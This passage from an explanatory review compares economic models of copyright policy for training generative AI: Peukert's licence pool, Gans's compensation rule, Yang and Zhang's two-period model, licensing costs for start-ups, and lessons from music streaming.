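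Peukert also assumes that the pool pays for exactly the works that would otherwise be missing, but no real authority could identify them. If the pool paid the same amount for every new work, four-fifths of the money would go to works that people would have made anyway, and the bill would rise from $2.2 billion to about $10 billion. Most of the difference would be a transfer from AI users to creators, which might be fair but would do little for output.

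The cost estimate is doubtful. Peukert prices a new work at $1.64, based on an estimate of what a song costs to produce, and that figure is far too low if taken literally. The calculation also seems to combine a monthly rate of ageing with yearly benefits. If $2.2 billion restores only one month's missing works, restoring a full year's would cost about $26 billion, and the exception would be the better option. Peukert warns that the numbers illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice.

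On the other side, the model counts new novels and pictures only as material for AI and leaves out the pleasure people get from them, so it could understate the benefit of paying for them. Economists writing for the US Copyright Office raise another benefit of payment. If developers can freely take anything on an open website, the owner of a work has a reason to move it behind a paywall, where ordinary readers can't see it either. A licence that paid for openly available work could prevent this even if it didn't lead anyone to create more.

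### Models that sometimes favour free training

*Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024) assumes that developers use too many works to negotiate with every owner, so under full copyright they train without protected works. With no copyright, they train on everything for free, but AI can reproduce or imitate a work closely enough that some people don't buy the original. Creators who expect this invest less in quality. In Gans's worked example, if they expect AI to reduce what people will pay for their work by a fifth, they lower its quality by a fifth.

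In Gans's model, free training beats full copyright when the works make good AI much cheaper to build and the expected harm to creators is small. A third rule can beat both. It lets developers train on everything, but a creator who later loses more than some threshold can sue for the lost profits. Developers need no permission in advance, and creators know they will get compensation if AI hurts them badly.

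That rule suits close imitation better than general competition. A newspaper might show that readers got its articles from a chatbot, but a romance author can't easily prove which of thousands of AI books took her sales, or how many sales she lost. Gans's model also leaves out AI works that compete without imitating anything in particular. It assumes that copyright owners and AI developers can't negotiate, whereas in a companion paper Gans finds that copyright can be desirable when they can bargain.

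In Yang and Zhang's two-period model, the effect of letting developers train on creators' work for free depends on how much human work is available for training. In each period, the most skilled creators work without AI, the next most skilled use it, and the rest make nothing. Only human work improves the next AI model. If developers already have plenty of old material, free training benefits everyone, because it leads to better tools and creators earn more by using them. If that material is scarce, free training can harm even AI development, since fewer people make the human work that the next AI model needs.

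They give video generation as an example of plenty and large language models as an example of scarcity. Even under scarcity, training without paying creators can be best if AI-generated works get little copyright protection. Strong protection encourages more creators to switch to AI, which makes human work scarcer still.

Yang and Zhang agree with Peukert that paying creators can be worthwhile when AI needs new human work. When it doesn't, free training can be the better policy in all three models. The models don't establish which situation we are in. Better synthetic training data would strengthen the argument for free training, but de Rassenfosse and colleagues cite research in which AI models trained on AI-generated material developed irreversible defects.

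### Would licensing favour the largest developers?

De Rassenfosse and colleagues warn that only the wealthiest developers may be able to afford to secure rights. Finding the owners can cost more than the licence. Peukert cites estimates that about 13 per cent of in-copyright books in the EU have owners who can't be identified or found, and that clearing the rights to a work can cost 20 to 50 times as much as digitising it. The number of songwriters and publishers with a share in each song has tripled over 60 years. A large developer can pay to find owners and clear rights, or sign a few deals with big publishers, but a start-up may not be able to do either.

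This is a good objection to a market of individual licences, but it applies much less to a statutory licence. A start-up wouldn't have to find the owners, and it would owe nothing until it had customers if the royalty were a percentage of sales. Administration would still take about 11 per cent of the royalties in Peukert's calculation, and if it took much more, or if developers faced little competition, the best royalty could fall close to zero.

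### What does licensed streaming suggest?

Recorded music is an encouraging precedent for licensing. Peukert cites research showing that the sales gains from French and Swedish anti-piracy laws typically vanished within six months. Licensed services had a more lasting effect, first iTunes, which sold single songs cheaply, and later Spotify, which offered a huge catalogue for a subscription. Unlicensed music listening has declined since 2010, and de Rassenfosse and colleagues credit such services with helping the industry's revenue recover.

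For AI, this suggests that a cheap, simple licence covering many works may bring in more money than suing developers one at a time. But Spotify won listeners by being more convenient than piracy, and a licence adds little convenience for a developer that already has a copy of every book. Such a developer will pay if the law requires it, or if the licence provides something it can't otherwise get, such as this morning's news or paywalled work.

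Streaming is a less useful guide to whether payment raises output, because cheap recording was already increasing the number of releases. Many musicians also complain that they earn very little from streaming. A training licence could likewise bring in billions of dollars without giving most creators much reason to make another work.
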